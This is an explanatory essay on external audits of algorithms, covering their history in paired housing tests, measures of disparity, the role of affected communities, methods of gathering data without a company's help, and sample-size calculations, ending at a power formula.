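# External audits of algorithms as a way to contest AI harms: who is affected, what access auditors need and what audits achieve

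## What is an external audit, and how can it contest a harm?

An algorithm audit is a systematic test of an automated system, done to hold someone to account for what the system does to people. The system may rank job applicants, decide who receives a welfare payment, pick out patients for extra care, order a social network's feed or answer questions as a chatbot. Auditors compare how it treats different people, judge the result against a stated standard and report what they find. An audit is external when the auditors did not build the system and take no money from those who build or use it. External auditors are typically academics, journalists or advocacy groups, and they usually work without the consent of the organisation they are auditing.

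*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a review of 341 academic papers and of audit work outside universities, sets four conditions for an audit. The assessors must work separately from the engineers who built the system, examine a particular, named target, measure it against stated expectations, and intend the result to have consequences. On this definition, a paper that measures bias in a toy model its authors trained themselves is not an audit, because nobody is accountable for that model. Unlike financial auditors, who must be given a company's books, most AI auditors get nothing from the company and must infer how the system works from its outputs, as the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa explains in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026).

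### Who pays, who asks and who publishes

In an internal audit, a company's own staff test its product. They can inspect the code and data and talk to the colleagues responsible for them, but their employer decides what they investigate and whether anyone outside the company learns of it. Internal audits usually stay private, but *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, gives Amazon as an exception. In 2018 news came out that the company had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models.

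In a commissioned audit, the organisation hires or funds an outside firm or researcher. How independent the auditor is depends on the terms, which differed widely at two companies that sell software for screening job candidates. Academics under contract to pymetrics examined its code, tried the system on deliberately biased data and published their methods and results. But pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors, so other researchers protested in an open letter when the company marketed it as a "third-party audit". HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA and then put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024), in *Making Algorithms Public*, add that HireVue did not let the audit cover its most controversial features, including its analysis of candidates' faces.

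The label "third-party" is a poor guide to whether an auditor is independent. Raji and colleagues point out that some people apply it to a consultant whom the company pays. By convention, the unpaid work of journalists and academics does not count as auditing at all. Birhane and colleagues class every hired auditor as internal. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) reports that the audited organisation pays the auditor in most third-party algorithm audits today. This is true even of some audits that the law requires. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) notes that under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the platforms select and pay the firms that audit them.

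Better audit terms can reduce the conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors of the leading AI companies disclose their financial ties, work under standard contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditing a company and working for it. Even then, the public might get only a redacted version of the report that the board would read in full.

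External auditors publish without asking permission and choose their own question. Choosing the question probably matters more. Raji and colleagues argue that internal audits follow compliance requirements and the company's own principles, so they consider the interests of regulators and customers at most. For example, a company that makes policing software serves the police who use it, but the people who live where the police patrol are not its customers and may want something quite different. A narrow question can even make matters worse. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, describes "audit washing", in which the audit lends credibility to an inadequate system.

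This freedom comes with weak access and little protection. External auditors have no right to see inside the system, and Birhane and colleagues warn that auditors are open to corporate retaliation and to attacks on their methods. Some get data in other ways. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), an audit of Uber's pay and pricing that Uber did not invite, relied on workers' legal right to demand copies of the data the company held about them.

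### From housing testers to algorithm audits

Audits were used to test for discrimination before they were applied to algorithms. After the Second World War, American social scientists and residents' groups began to document discrimination in their own communities. By 1950 the Committee on Civil Rights in East Manhattan was testing restaurants. The same committee ran the earliest published housing audits that Oh and Yinger (2015) could find in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* In November 1953 and March 1954, a Black tester would visit an estate agent and ask about a certain type of apartment. After that tester left, a white tester would make the same request at the same office. The committee counted a difference in treatment as discrimination, and found it at 22 of 27 firms.

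Paired testing still compares two applicants who match in everything that ought to matter and differ in one trait. In 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) used it to measure discrimination nationwide. *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement* (Turner and James, 2015) puts the total at 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas.

Two human testers never match perfectly, so researchers moved to written applications, where they can assign the trait at random by changing a name. Oh and Yinger trace the first such test to a British study of employment in 1970. In the best-known American one, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers near-identical résumés, and those with typically white names drew 50% more callbacks for interviews. Written tests are more precise, but researchers see only the first reply, while a tester in the office also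 learns which flats the agent shows and on what terms.

American Airlines ran SABRE, a booking system that travel agents used for many airlines, and its staff tuned the display to favour the company's own flights. Competitors noticed flights missing from the results and compiled the evidence. Metaxa counts their work among the earliest known AI audits. The airline's president told Congress that preferential display was the reason for building the system. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

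*Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) built directly on the résumé studies. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard computer scientist, had found that a search for her own name brought up an advertisement asking whether she had been arrested, though the company behind it held no arrest record for her. She took lists of typically Black and typically white first names, many of them from the Bertrand and Mullainathan study, found real people with those names and searched for 2,184 full names on two websites. Names such as DeShawn and Jermaine brought up arrest advertisements in at least 81% of searches on either site. For names such as Geoffrey and Emma, the figure never passed 60% and was often far lower. The advertiser replied that it had given Google the same texts for groups of last names, without regard to first names. Sweeney's test could establish the pattern, but not whether the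 advertiser, Google's software or the public's clicking habits had produced it.

A year later, *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed the algorithm audit as a general research programme modelled on these field experiments. It kept much of their design, including matched inputs, deception and simple percentages that a judge can follow. Audits waste innocent people's time without their consent, which Sandvig and colleagues thought defensible only where the question is important enough. HUD wanted to know how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an algorithm audit usually examines one platform.

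*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) traces audit studies to a tradition of social justice and participatory action. The early testers belonged to the groups whose treatment was in question. Audits have since lost some of this participation, because a script that submits invented names doesn't need testers from those groups.

### One refusal and a pattern

People can contest automated decisions in two ways. An individual can appeal against a decision and, if the appeal succeeds, get the job interview or the benefit, but the system does not change. Or a group can challenge the system itself and demand that its owner change it, withdraw it or compensate everyone it has harmed. The second kind of challenge needs evidence of a pattern, which a single rejected applicant does not have.

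Suppose that hiring software selects 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 equally qualified women. Had it selected women at the same rate as men, 18 of the 58 rejected women would have been selected, but the figures do not show which 18. A rejected woman sees only her own result, and since the software also rejects 40 men, she cannot tell from her rejection whether it is biased. Bias is harder still to detect in personalised systems because, as Sandvig and colleagues observe, each user sees a different version of the output and one person's trials cannot cover them all. Yet in the United States, according to the worker-advocacy group NELP, workers must spot and report discrimination themselves, and government agencies rarely look for it.

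Testers supply the missing comparison. In August 1960 a Black family in New York was told that a Brooklyn apartment they wanted was no longer available. The local branch of the Congress of Racial Equality, a civil rights group, had other people call about it. Over five days, white callers were told that the apartment was available, while callers who said they were Black were told that it was taken. The calls exposed the lie told to the family. In Chicago six years later, campaigners tested estate agents systematically and, as Oh and Yinger recount, gathered enough evidence to file 74 complaints against 16 brokers just before a housing summit with the mayor.

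Turner and James explain that a court needs the facts of a specific encounter between specific people, while a researcher needs a representative sample and a fixed procedure. HUD agreed by contract that findings about individual landlords in its recent studies could be used to decide where to test next, but not as evidence in court. This difference should be smaller for algorithms. A pattern across a thousand landlords combines many separate decisions, but a pattern across a thousand applications handled by one system is a fact about that system and its owner.

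### What kinds of harm an audit can look for

The most familiar harm is a lost opportunity, as when a lender's software denies mortgages to people of colour more readily than to comparable white applicants. Other systems turn nobody away but serve some people worse. Metaxa's laboratory asked chatbots about abortion law in all 50 US states and checked the answers against the statutes. Penn Engineering reports an average accuracy of about 78%, with 99% in Vermont and 44% in North Dakota. Accuracy was lower in states with more restrictive laws, where a wrong answer could do the most harm.

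Demeaning portrayal is a separate harm because it can injure people who never used the system. The advertisements Sweeney studied suggested a criminal past to any employer or acquaintance who searched for the person's name.

Audits are least suited to contesting surveillance. ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection system, drew complaints that it mistook city noises for gunfire, invaded privacy and brought too many police into some neighbourhoods. Counting errors addresses only the first complaint. After the 2018 audit *Gender Shades*, critics of face recognition similarly argued that making a surveillance tool more accurate may make it worse for the people being watched. Geiger and colleagues conclude that audits seldom settle such disputes, and that much of their value comes from giving the public something definite to argue about, including whether an institution should use the system at all.

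### How auditors measure a disparity

Most audits that compare groups rely on a few measures. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome. In the hiring example, it is 0.60 for the men and 0.42 for the women. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, which gives 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason for scrutiny. Sweeney notes that an employer below that line may be held responsible for discrimination whether or not anyone intended it.

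The ratio ignores how many people the auditor counted. The two-sample z-test takes the numbers into account by dividing the gap between two selection rates by the size of gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. If the system treated the groups alike, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about one time in twenty, and auditors commonly use these values as their threshold.

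| Selected, first group | Selected, second group | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 6,000 of 10,000 | 5,400 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 8.6 |

With 100 people in each group, chance would produce a gap this large about once in ninety tries. With ten in each, the ratio looks slightly worse, but chance would produce such a gap more than a third of the time, and the formula is only approximate for groups that small. An auditor with twenty cases has reason to collect more, but not yet enough evidence for an accusation. In the last row, the system passes the four-fifths rule comfortably, yet the difference between the groups is almost certainly not due to chance. If the second group had been selected at the same rate as the first, 600 more of its members would have been selected.

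When an outcome is an amount, such as the rent an agent quotes or the number of homes a buyer sees, auditors report the gap in average outcomes, which is one group's mean minus the other's. In paired tests, they can also report a gross measure, the share of pairs in which the white tester fared better, and a net measure, which subtracts the share in which the minority tester did. Turner and James prefer the net measure because an agent in a hurry may show the second visitor fewer homes regardless of race. When HUD's researchers sent two testers of the same race to the same agent, the agent often treated them differently too. In the 2012 national study, the net measure for the number of homes shown to Black and white buyers was 9 percentage points.

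None of these measures shows whether a decision was correct. Where a system makes predictions, auditors can check them against what happened later. The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who should not have been. If 200 defendants committed no further crime and a risk score had marked 50 of them as dangerous, the rate is 25%. The false negative rate is the share missed among people who should have been flagged. Which error causes harm depends on what a flag leads to. A false positive can keep a defendant in jail, which was the concern behind the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 investigation of the COMPAS risk score. In a clinic, a false negative can leave a sick patient untreated.

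## Who is affected, who is not, and what does each contribute to an audit?

Every measure of disparity compares people who fare badly with people who fare better, so an audit needs evidence about both. Someone also has to suspect a problem, and someone needs the means to test for it. One person can rarely do all of this, because what people know about a system depends on how they encounter it.

### Harmed, favoured or untouched

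Some people know that a system has harmed them. When an algorithm determined cuts to the welfare support of people with developmental disabilities in Idaho, they would almost certainly have noticed the cuts, even if they could not see how the algorithm had produced them.

Some people affected by an algorithm do not know it exists. Prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi, a tool that estimates how likely an inmate is to reoffend. Staff make the final decision on parole and may depart from the tool's result, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that they seem to agree with it in the great majority of cases. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, interviewed inmates and staff about RisCanvi. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, reports that the people the tool affected most directly were the least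 aware that it existed.

Inmates are also subject to a system they never use, since prison workers supply the information that goes into RisCanvi. Similarly, recruiters use hiring software, but its output affects applicants. An auditor who consulted only the users of CV-screening software would therefore hear from recruiters and miss the applicants.

People whom a system favours have even less reason to investigate it. A man who gets an interview will not usually ask whether an equally qualified woman got one too, but an auditor needs both their results. Many auditors study systems that do not affect them.

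The same person can be in more than one of these positions. A teacher who plans lessons with a chatbot is its user, but her pupils will learn any mistakes it makes.

### What affected people contribute

Audits often start with a suspicion from someone the system has harmed. ProPublica and The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology companies, learn of harms through tips from the public, and Birhane and colleagues found that law firms typically begin after individual or collective complaints. These audits therefore happen after the system is in use. Sometimes the company itself follows up. After Twitter users noticed bias in the software that cropped their photographs, the company released the code in 2021 and offered cash prizes to people who could demonstrate bias or potential harm.

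Affected people may also recognise harm in an output that an outsider would consider normal. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) ran four one-hour workshops with 22 educators at two public elementary schools on the Hawaiian island of O‘ahu. Public schools in Hawai‘i must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and 15 of the 22 educators already used AI in their teaching. The researchers showed them real outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini, including a maths puzzle for fifth-graders in Honolulu about three friends picking pineapples. An outsider who checked the sums would have noticed that one of the children must have picked 4.8 pineapples. Most of the educators objected to the use of pineapples, which recall the plantations' part in the colonisation of Hawai‘i. Some would have preferred taro, which is part of their pupils' lives.

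The educators raised five concerns about how AI represents Hawaiian culture. They had seen factual errors, such as a chatbot mixing up two traditional stories about Maui. They also complained of shallow references, history told from the Western side, pictures in which everyone in Hawai‘i looked Polynesian, and a living culture presented as belonging to the past. An outside fact-checker could find many of the factual errors, but the other four problems are harder to spot without knowing Hawai‘i. One participant said that somebody in Kansas might well believe a generated picture of a Hawaiian classroom.

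The educators' knowledge also changed the design of the audit. When asked what tools would help them, they said they wanted to trace an output's sources, see which perspectives it included or left out, and flag problems. A citation checker would not be enough for tracing sources, because traditional stories and proverbs have several legitimate versions, and participants judged a version by who had taught the person telling it. The researchers had set out to build a general-purpose tool for educators in Hawai‘i and gave up the idea after the workshops. They sketched a replacement but did not test it, so the study is evidence of what these educators would look for but not of how much they would find.

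Eticas has relied on affected communities and the groups that work with them mainly for access to people and data. For its audit of RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool used in prisons, it worked with Irídia, an organisation that defends inmates' rights. Irídia identified the interviewees, built trust with them and conducted the interviews. Prison workers said they did not know how RisCanvi worked and did not feel able to contradict its risk estimates, so the high rate of agreement between staff and tool may not reflect independent judgement. Eticas also tested the tool's predictions statistically, using substitute data because almost no data was public. Desmarais (2024) reports in Euronews that the audit found "substantial deficiencies" in the tool's reliability. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* adds that RisCanvi fails to give inmates, lawyers and judges the assurances they need.

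In another audit, Eticas is examining whether ride-hailing apps such as Uber and Bolt charge more or give worse service in Roma neighbourhoods in Spain. The apps' pricing depends heavily on past journeys in very small areas, so the auditors need to know exactly where Roma communities live. Official records are poor because many Roma live in informal settlements and avoid government censuses. Fundación Secretariado Gitano, which has worked with Roma communities for years, supplied its own dataset of locations. The audit was still unfinished in January 2025.

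Individuals can supply records too, as workers did for the audit of Uber's pay.

Finally, affected people can sue. Courts require a claimant who has suffered a loss, and an auditor unaffected by the system usually hasn't. In the Idaho case, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained an injunction that stopped the cuts. It could not have brought the case without the people who had lost support, however good its analysis of the algorithm was.

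### What unaffected people contribute

The most basic contribution of unaffected people is their own results, which auditors can compare with those of the affected group. Zurich Insurance's Azul system in Spain scans a customer's face through a webcam, estimates age, body mass index and whether the person smokes, and sets a price for life insurance. Eticas wanted to know how such systems treat people with Down syndrome. Cedown Jerez, a Spanish organisation that supports people with the condition, recruited participants willing to donate their data. Eticas' *The Impact of Facial Recognition on People with Disabilities* reports an age-prediction inaccuracy of 7.19% for participants with Down syndrome, about 1.6 times the 4.45% for participants without it. Some predictions were as much as 21 years out. Without the results from the second group, the 7.19% might only mean that the software is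 bad at guessing ages.

Auditors need to seek out comparison data from people who are not affected, because people with nothing to complain about do not come forward. One way is to use matched testers, such as the white callers in the Brooklyn apartment case, who had no grievance of their own but supplied the proof the Black family needed. In the ride-hailing audit, fares from Roma neighbourhoods will show little until Eticas compares them with fares for similar trips elsewhere.

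Unaffected people also bring skills and money. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues found that even experienced campaigners often know little about AI, which makes it harder for them to describe what a system does or challenge it. The auditors surveyed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* ranked cost among their two biggest barriers. Making audits accessible to people without technical training is also expensive. The PHAWM project received £3.5 million for this purpose and involves more than 30 researchers, according to the University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026).

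Being able to criticise a system safely may matter as much as money. A prisoner who criticises a risk score still needs the prison staff's good opinion to get parole, and a driver who accuses an app of underpaying still depends on it for work. University researchers and journalists who publish the same criticisms may face retaliation from the company, but they don't depend on the system for parole or work.

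### Who actually audits

The only broad counts of who audits AI are several years old. *Who Audits the Auditors?* listed 438 people and 189 organisations involved in auditing or related work and received 152 survey responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and 11 called themselves third-party auditors. Africa, Asia and South America contributed one response each.

Of the 46 auditors who answered a question about participation, 19 (41%) called it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm. Only two (4%) linked to documents showing that they had done so. Client confidentiality probably explains part of the gap, since few auditors shared documents of any kind. But in an interview, one head of internal audit described seeing plenty of workshops and sticky notes but never seeing any of it "translate into model and into code and into data". The researchers did not ask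 auditors for their own demographics or systematically seek out community-based auditors, so the survey does not show how many auditors belonged to the groups they were studying, and it may undercount audits led by affected people.

In the same survey, age, race or ethnicity, and sex were the only protected categories that more than half of the auditors said they considered, which suggests that many auditors overlook other groups. An executive at pymetrics said that the law did not require its clients to check for disparate impact on very small groups, and that small samples were a problem. He has a point about the statistics, so a small group may need an organisation such as Cedown Jerez to gather enough people for a test. *Invisible No More* (2023), Eticas' report on face recognition, credits *Gender Shades* with inspiring its focus on the communities left behind.

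In the academic audits from 2018 to 2022 that Birhane and colleagues reviewed, affected people were often absent. Many prominent papers were collaborations between universities and large technology companies, which usually examined their own systems. Affected people were most likely to take part in what the review calls ecosystem audits, which study the communities around a system as well as its software. One included workshops with families affected by child-welfare algorithms and the front-line workers who served them. Even in this category, six of the 15 abstracts mentioned interviews, workshops or similar methods, and two used the word "participatory". Abstracts omit details, so the true numbers may be higher. Outside universities, by contrast, civil society organisations usually acted on behalf of people harmed by a system, and journalists drew on interviews and donated data.

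Nobody appears to have repeated either count since chatbots came into wide use, but recent papers still make the same complaint. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) notes that AI researchers and practitioners create and run many audits but may have little connection to the communities experiencing the harm.

### Do affected people find different problems?

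Companies involve users in audits partly because they expect users to notice things that their own staff miss. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies who had tried involving users, in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*. One of the practitioners' main motives was to overcome their team's blind spots. They also wanted evidence from users that would help them argue for fairness work inside their companies.

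The closest thing to a test of this expectation comes from Stanford, where researchers built IndieLabel, a web tool that lets ordinary people audit Perspective API. Perspective API is a widely used program that scores how "toxic" a piece of text is, and publishers such as *The New York Times* use it to flag or reject comments. According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), the auditor first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale. In about 30 seconds, the tool trains a model of the auditor's judgments and predicts their ratings of a much larger set. The auditor then picks a topic, sees where Perspective API's scores differ from the predictions, and selects examples for a report to the developer. Auditing several topics takes about half an hour.

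Seventeen people without technical training tried it. Together they found the kinds of problem that earlier expert audits had found, and some that those audits had not raised. For example, Perspective API too readily flagged comments that discussed race or sexual assault, and comments containing former slurs that marginalised groups now use for themselves.

This is good evidence that laypeople can audit such a system and contribute something new, but weaker evidence that they can do so because they are affected by it. The study compared their audits with experts' past work, and no group of experts used IndieLabel for the same half-hour, so the tool may explain part of the result. People without technical training are also not necessarily the people whose comments Perspective API wrongly removes.

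The Hawai‘i workshops come closer to comparing insiders with outsiders, though the comparison was unplanned. The researchers showed every group generated pictures that misrepresented an *‘ohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth. Participants in one workshop had never heard of the object, so they had nothing to check the pictures against. In another, a Native Hawaiian educator rejected the images and said that many new teachers from the mainland would use them "without thinking twice". This contrast rests on a few remarks from people who had chosen to attend.

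A proper experiment would give people inside and outside the affected group the same system, tool and amount of time, then count the genuine problems each group found. No such experiment seems to have been done for algorithm audits. It would be difficult to decide who should judge which problems are genuine. A panel of non-members will wrongly dismiss any harms that only members of the affected group can recognise, while a panel of members may favour their own group's findings.

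### Should affected people set the question?

Galdon-Clavell and colleagues argue that outside experts auditing alone can test only the hypotheses that occur to them. They want communities to help choose the system, define the harm and plan what to do with the results. A review by Birhane and colleagues supports this view. They found that the choice of target, harm and goal was more likely to determine an audit's effectiveness than the details of how the auditors carried it out. If so, whoever makes those choices has much of the influence over the outcome, and the people who bear the harm have a strong claim to that influence.

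The prison audit shows one limit of this argument. Inmates who do not know that RisCanvi exists cannot ask for an audit of it, so someone else has to raise the question first and explain the system to them. The other objections concern the burden of taking part and whom the participants represent.

Auditing takes work, and the community may get little in return. The educators in Hawai‘i received a $40 gift card for an hour's workshop, which is reasonable pay for an hour. Running the tool they wanted would take far longer, because people who know the culture would have to collect trusted sources, record who had taught whom and review other people's reports. Some educators already felt that they had to double-check everything a chatbot produced. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues similarly criticize bias bounties such as Twitter's for leaving individual users to build a case that they may lack the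 technical knowledge to make. They propose that professional auditors share the work, which means somebody must pay the auditors.

Taking part can also put people at risk. Some of the Hawaiian-language teachers were afraid to put their materials online because hostile readers might use them against Hawaiians. The Roma case is more worrying, because a map of settlements that helps an auditor compare fares could also help someone who wants the residents gone. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues recommend written consent, removing identifying details and restricting access to the original data. These precautions protect individuals better than they protect a settlement, because the auditor needs the settlement's location.

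The people who attend audit workshops may not represent everyone affected. The Hawai‘i workshops took place after school hours, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that teachers who dislike AI stayed away. *Queering the Audits* (2026) describes a 90-minute workshop in which 16 queer attendees of an AI conference audited AI systems for harms to queer people. All had technical expertise, which helped them understand the systems, but they may have had different worries from queer people who work in other fields. The organisers had also chosen the scenarios in advance.

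Partner organisations can have interests of their own. In an earlier audit of Uber, Cabify and Bolt, Eticas worked with the Taxi Project. Eticas' *(Un)Fairness in Mobility* reports higher fares in low-income areas, which harm passengers. But the Taxi Project's vice-president, Carlos Rodríguez, also works for a Barcelona taxi association, according to his byline in *Uber and Cabify violate the rights of users*. Taxi drivers have a stake in how these apps operate, but they compete with the apps and can't simply speak for passengers. This doesn't make the fare findings wrong. American Airlines' competitors were also acting in their own interest when they gathered evidence about SABRE, and they were right about it.

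Even a representative group will disagree. Some IndieLabel auditors objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when a comment used it as an insult, while others wanted every use removed. In Hawai‘i, a few participants saw nothing biased in the pineapple puzzle. The practitioners whom Deng and colleagues interviewed pointed out that taking a vote can make matters worse. Suppose that 100 people review a comment and ten of them belong to the group it insults. If nine of those ten find it harmful but only 12 of the other 90 do, the comment passes by 79 votes to 21 and the audit misses the harm to that group.

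Auditors can avoid this by reporting each group's judgments separately. Zhao and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to people with deeper cultural knowledge, while recording the reasons on each side. This weighting should work well for a bamboo stamp, because only some people know what it looks like. It is less useful for the slur, because people who know the word equally well still disagree about whether it should be allowed.

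None of these objections is a good reason to leave affected people out, but they do suggest dividing the work. Affected people would have the main say over which harms matter and what should be done about them, while the auditors would look for people who did not volunteer and collect the comparison data.

Many participatory audits give affected people much less than this. With the PHAWM tool, participants choose their own criteria and each gives the system a pass or a fail. But the organisation that starts the audit decides whom to invite, collects the results and draws up the action plan. If that organisation also built or runs the system, the audit is internal, even though outsiders take part. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) finds that few approaches to AI harm involve affected people in deciding how to respond after it happens.

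Affected people may also want something other than a better system. The educators in Hawai‘i rarely talked about changing ChatGPT or Gemini. They wanted to decide whether a lesson plan suited their classroom, or whether to use AI at all. They disagreed about who should run an auditing tool for them. One workshop favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school.

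## How do outsiders test a system without its owner's help?

External auditors must find evidence that the company has not given them. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, catalogued 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners. Many of the tools help to evaluate a system, but the practitioners struggled to get good data and often built their own software. Outsiders have six main ways to get data. They can submit matched test cases, run accounts that imitate users, copy public pages, collect records from volunteers, request government files, or rebuild the system from its documents.

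### Matched inputs

The paired tests that housing campaigners ran in the 1950s also work on software that accepts applications or questions from strangers. Auditors copy a realistic input, change one trait in the copy and submit both versions, then repeat this with many other inputs.

This design supports a causal claim because the auditors decide which version has the trait. In the earlier hiring example, the software selected 60 men but only 42 equally qualified women. Sex may not be the reason for that gap. The women may have applied for more competitive jobs, and software that ignored sex could then produce the same figures. Matched applications go to the same job, so competition cannot explain a gap between them.

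Studies of observed outcomes often overlook this problem. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared how often language models gave good scores to candidates from different groups. DeepSeek R1, the best of the general-purpose models, had an impact ratio of 0.809, barely above the four-fifths threshold. The study concludes that the disparities it found are too large to be noise and must come from bias inherent in the models. But they could also come from differences between the groups of candidates.

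Matched inputs have the opposite weakness. Software that marks applicants down for career breaks may reject far more women, because more women take breaks. It will still pass a matched test, because it treats a man and a woman with the same break alike. A matched test also can't show how many real applicants missed out on a job.

Auditors typically go wrong by overlooking a second difference between the groups they compare. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, caught this error in their own hiring test. When they reworded the test's instructions, a gap of 0.32 points against Black applicants seemed to appear, because the Black names were on weaker applications. The gap shrank to 0.01 points when they compared ratings of the same applications.

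### Imitation users, scraping and donated data

A social network's recommendations depend on what a user has done before, so auditors who want to test its feed need accounts with a history. They might program two accounts to pose as teenagers of the same age and location, have one linger on dieting videos, and record what the network recommends to each. This experiment can show that the behaviour changed the feed, but not how many real teenagers see such a feed, because the auditors invented the behaviour. The most common mistake is to make an account behave unlike a person, for example by having it watch videos around the clock, which may also lead the platform to detect it. Auditors should also run some identical accounts to measure the small differences between feeds that the behaviour didn't cause.

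Scraping means using a program to download public pages in bulk, such as those showing prices, job advertisements or search results. It can show what a site offered, where and when, and it can cover far more pages than a person could. But it can't capture pages behind a login or show why a price changed. Auditors are wrong to assume that every visitor gets the same pages the scraper downloaded, because a site may tailor its pages to the visitor's location or device. Many sites also forbid scraping, which exposes auditors to legal risk.

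With data donation, auditors don't have to invent user behaviour or get past a login. Volunteers install a browser extension that records what they see, send in screenshots, or ask the company for their own data, as the Uber drivers did. The records show what happened to real people, but the volunteers are rarely typical. Drivers who feel cheated have more reason to join an audit of pay, so the average loss among volunteers may be higher than the average among all drivers. Auditors can reduce this problem by giving every volunteer the same task. In a test of Instacart, volunteers looked up the same groceries at the same time, so their shopping habits could not explain the differences in price.

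### Public records and reconstructions

Government agencies often have to release records on request, and these can include scores, manuals and contracts with suppliers. ProPublica got its COMPAS scores from a Florida sheriff's office through such a request, then looked up whether the defendants had been arrested again. A test with invented defendants could not have shown what happened to people after the system scored them. But real defendants differ in many ways at once, so differences in their outcomes have competing explanations that a test with matched inputs would remove. Auditors also tend to make errors when they link one set of records to another, since two people may share a name. Arrests are an imperfect record of crime because they depend on where the police patrol.

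If an agency publishes the formula behind a decision, auditors can program it themselves and run as many cases as they like. If the formula is secret, they may find a public component to test. Birhane and colleagues describe an audit of Proctorio, which monitors students during online exams, that tested OpenCV, the open-source software Proctorio was built on. A reconstruction shows how the documented design behaves, but the company may have changed the settings or added other steps. To guard against blaming the product for faults in their copy, auditors can run the copy on cases for which they already have the real decision.

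### Why a name is not a group

In a résumé test, auditors change the applicant's name and draw conclusions about the effect of race or sex. These conclusions are valid only if the system associates the name with the group and with little else.

Language models often fail to associate a name with a race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) gave models text containing cues that the user was Black and asked them to infer the user's race. GPT-5.2 inferred from names that the user was Black in 8.6% to 35.6% of cases, and Llama 3.1 did so in 4.7% to 11.2%. A model may react to a name without stating a race when asked, so these figures probably understate the effect of names. Even so, an audit that relies on weak cues will understate bias. If a model treats one in five of the names as Black and marks those applicants down by 10 points,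 the audit will find a gap of only 2 points.

Names also convey age, class and nationality. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of language models in hiring, lending and medical triage, does not treat its results for Hispanic names as effects of race, because the names may also have suggested that the applicant was an immigrant.

Some effects come from a particular name rather than the group it suggests. In *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), researchers gave every candidate in a pool the same name, ranked the pool, and then replaced that name with another throughout. The order should have stayed the same because the candidates still shared a name, but the top candidate changed in 17% of trials with ten candidates and 45.5% of trials with fifty. Auditors who use one name per group can easily mistake this instability for discrimination.

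Auditors can strengthen the signal with other cues. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, added titles, pronouns, memberships and languages to their résumés. Four models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time. However, a second language or membership of a professional society can be a real qualification. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, signalled race in one test by adding an affiliation with a historically Black college or a mostly white one, and they acknowledge that colleges also differ in prestige.

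Comparing résumés that differ only in the name also misses bias against how people write, because both résumés use identical standard English. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) reports that language models can associate English dialects with stereotypes.

### How many cases does an audit need?

Suppose that a system approves a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of another, and that auditors draw n unrelated cases from each. The gap they measure will vary from sample to sample. Its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is:

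SE = √[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n ]

Auditors who use the 5% significance threshold report a difference only when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, about half of all samples would fall short and the audit would miss the harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power), the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The gap therefore has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

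n = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

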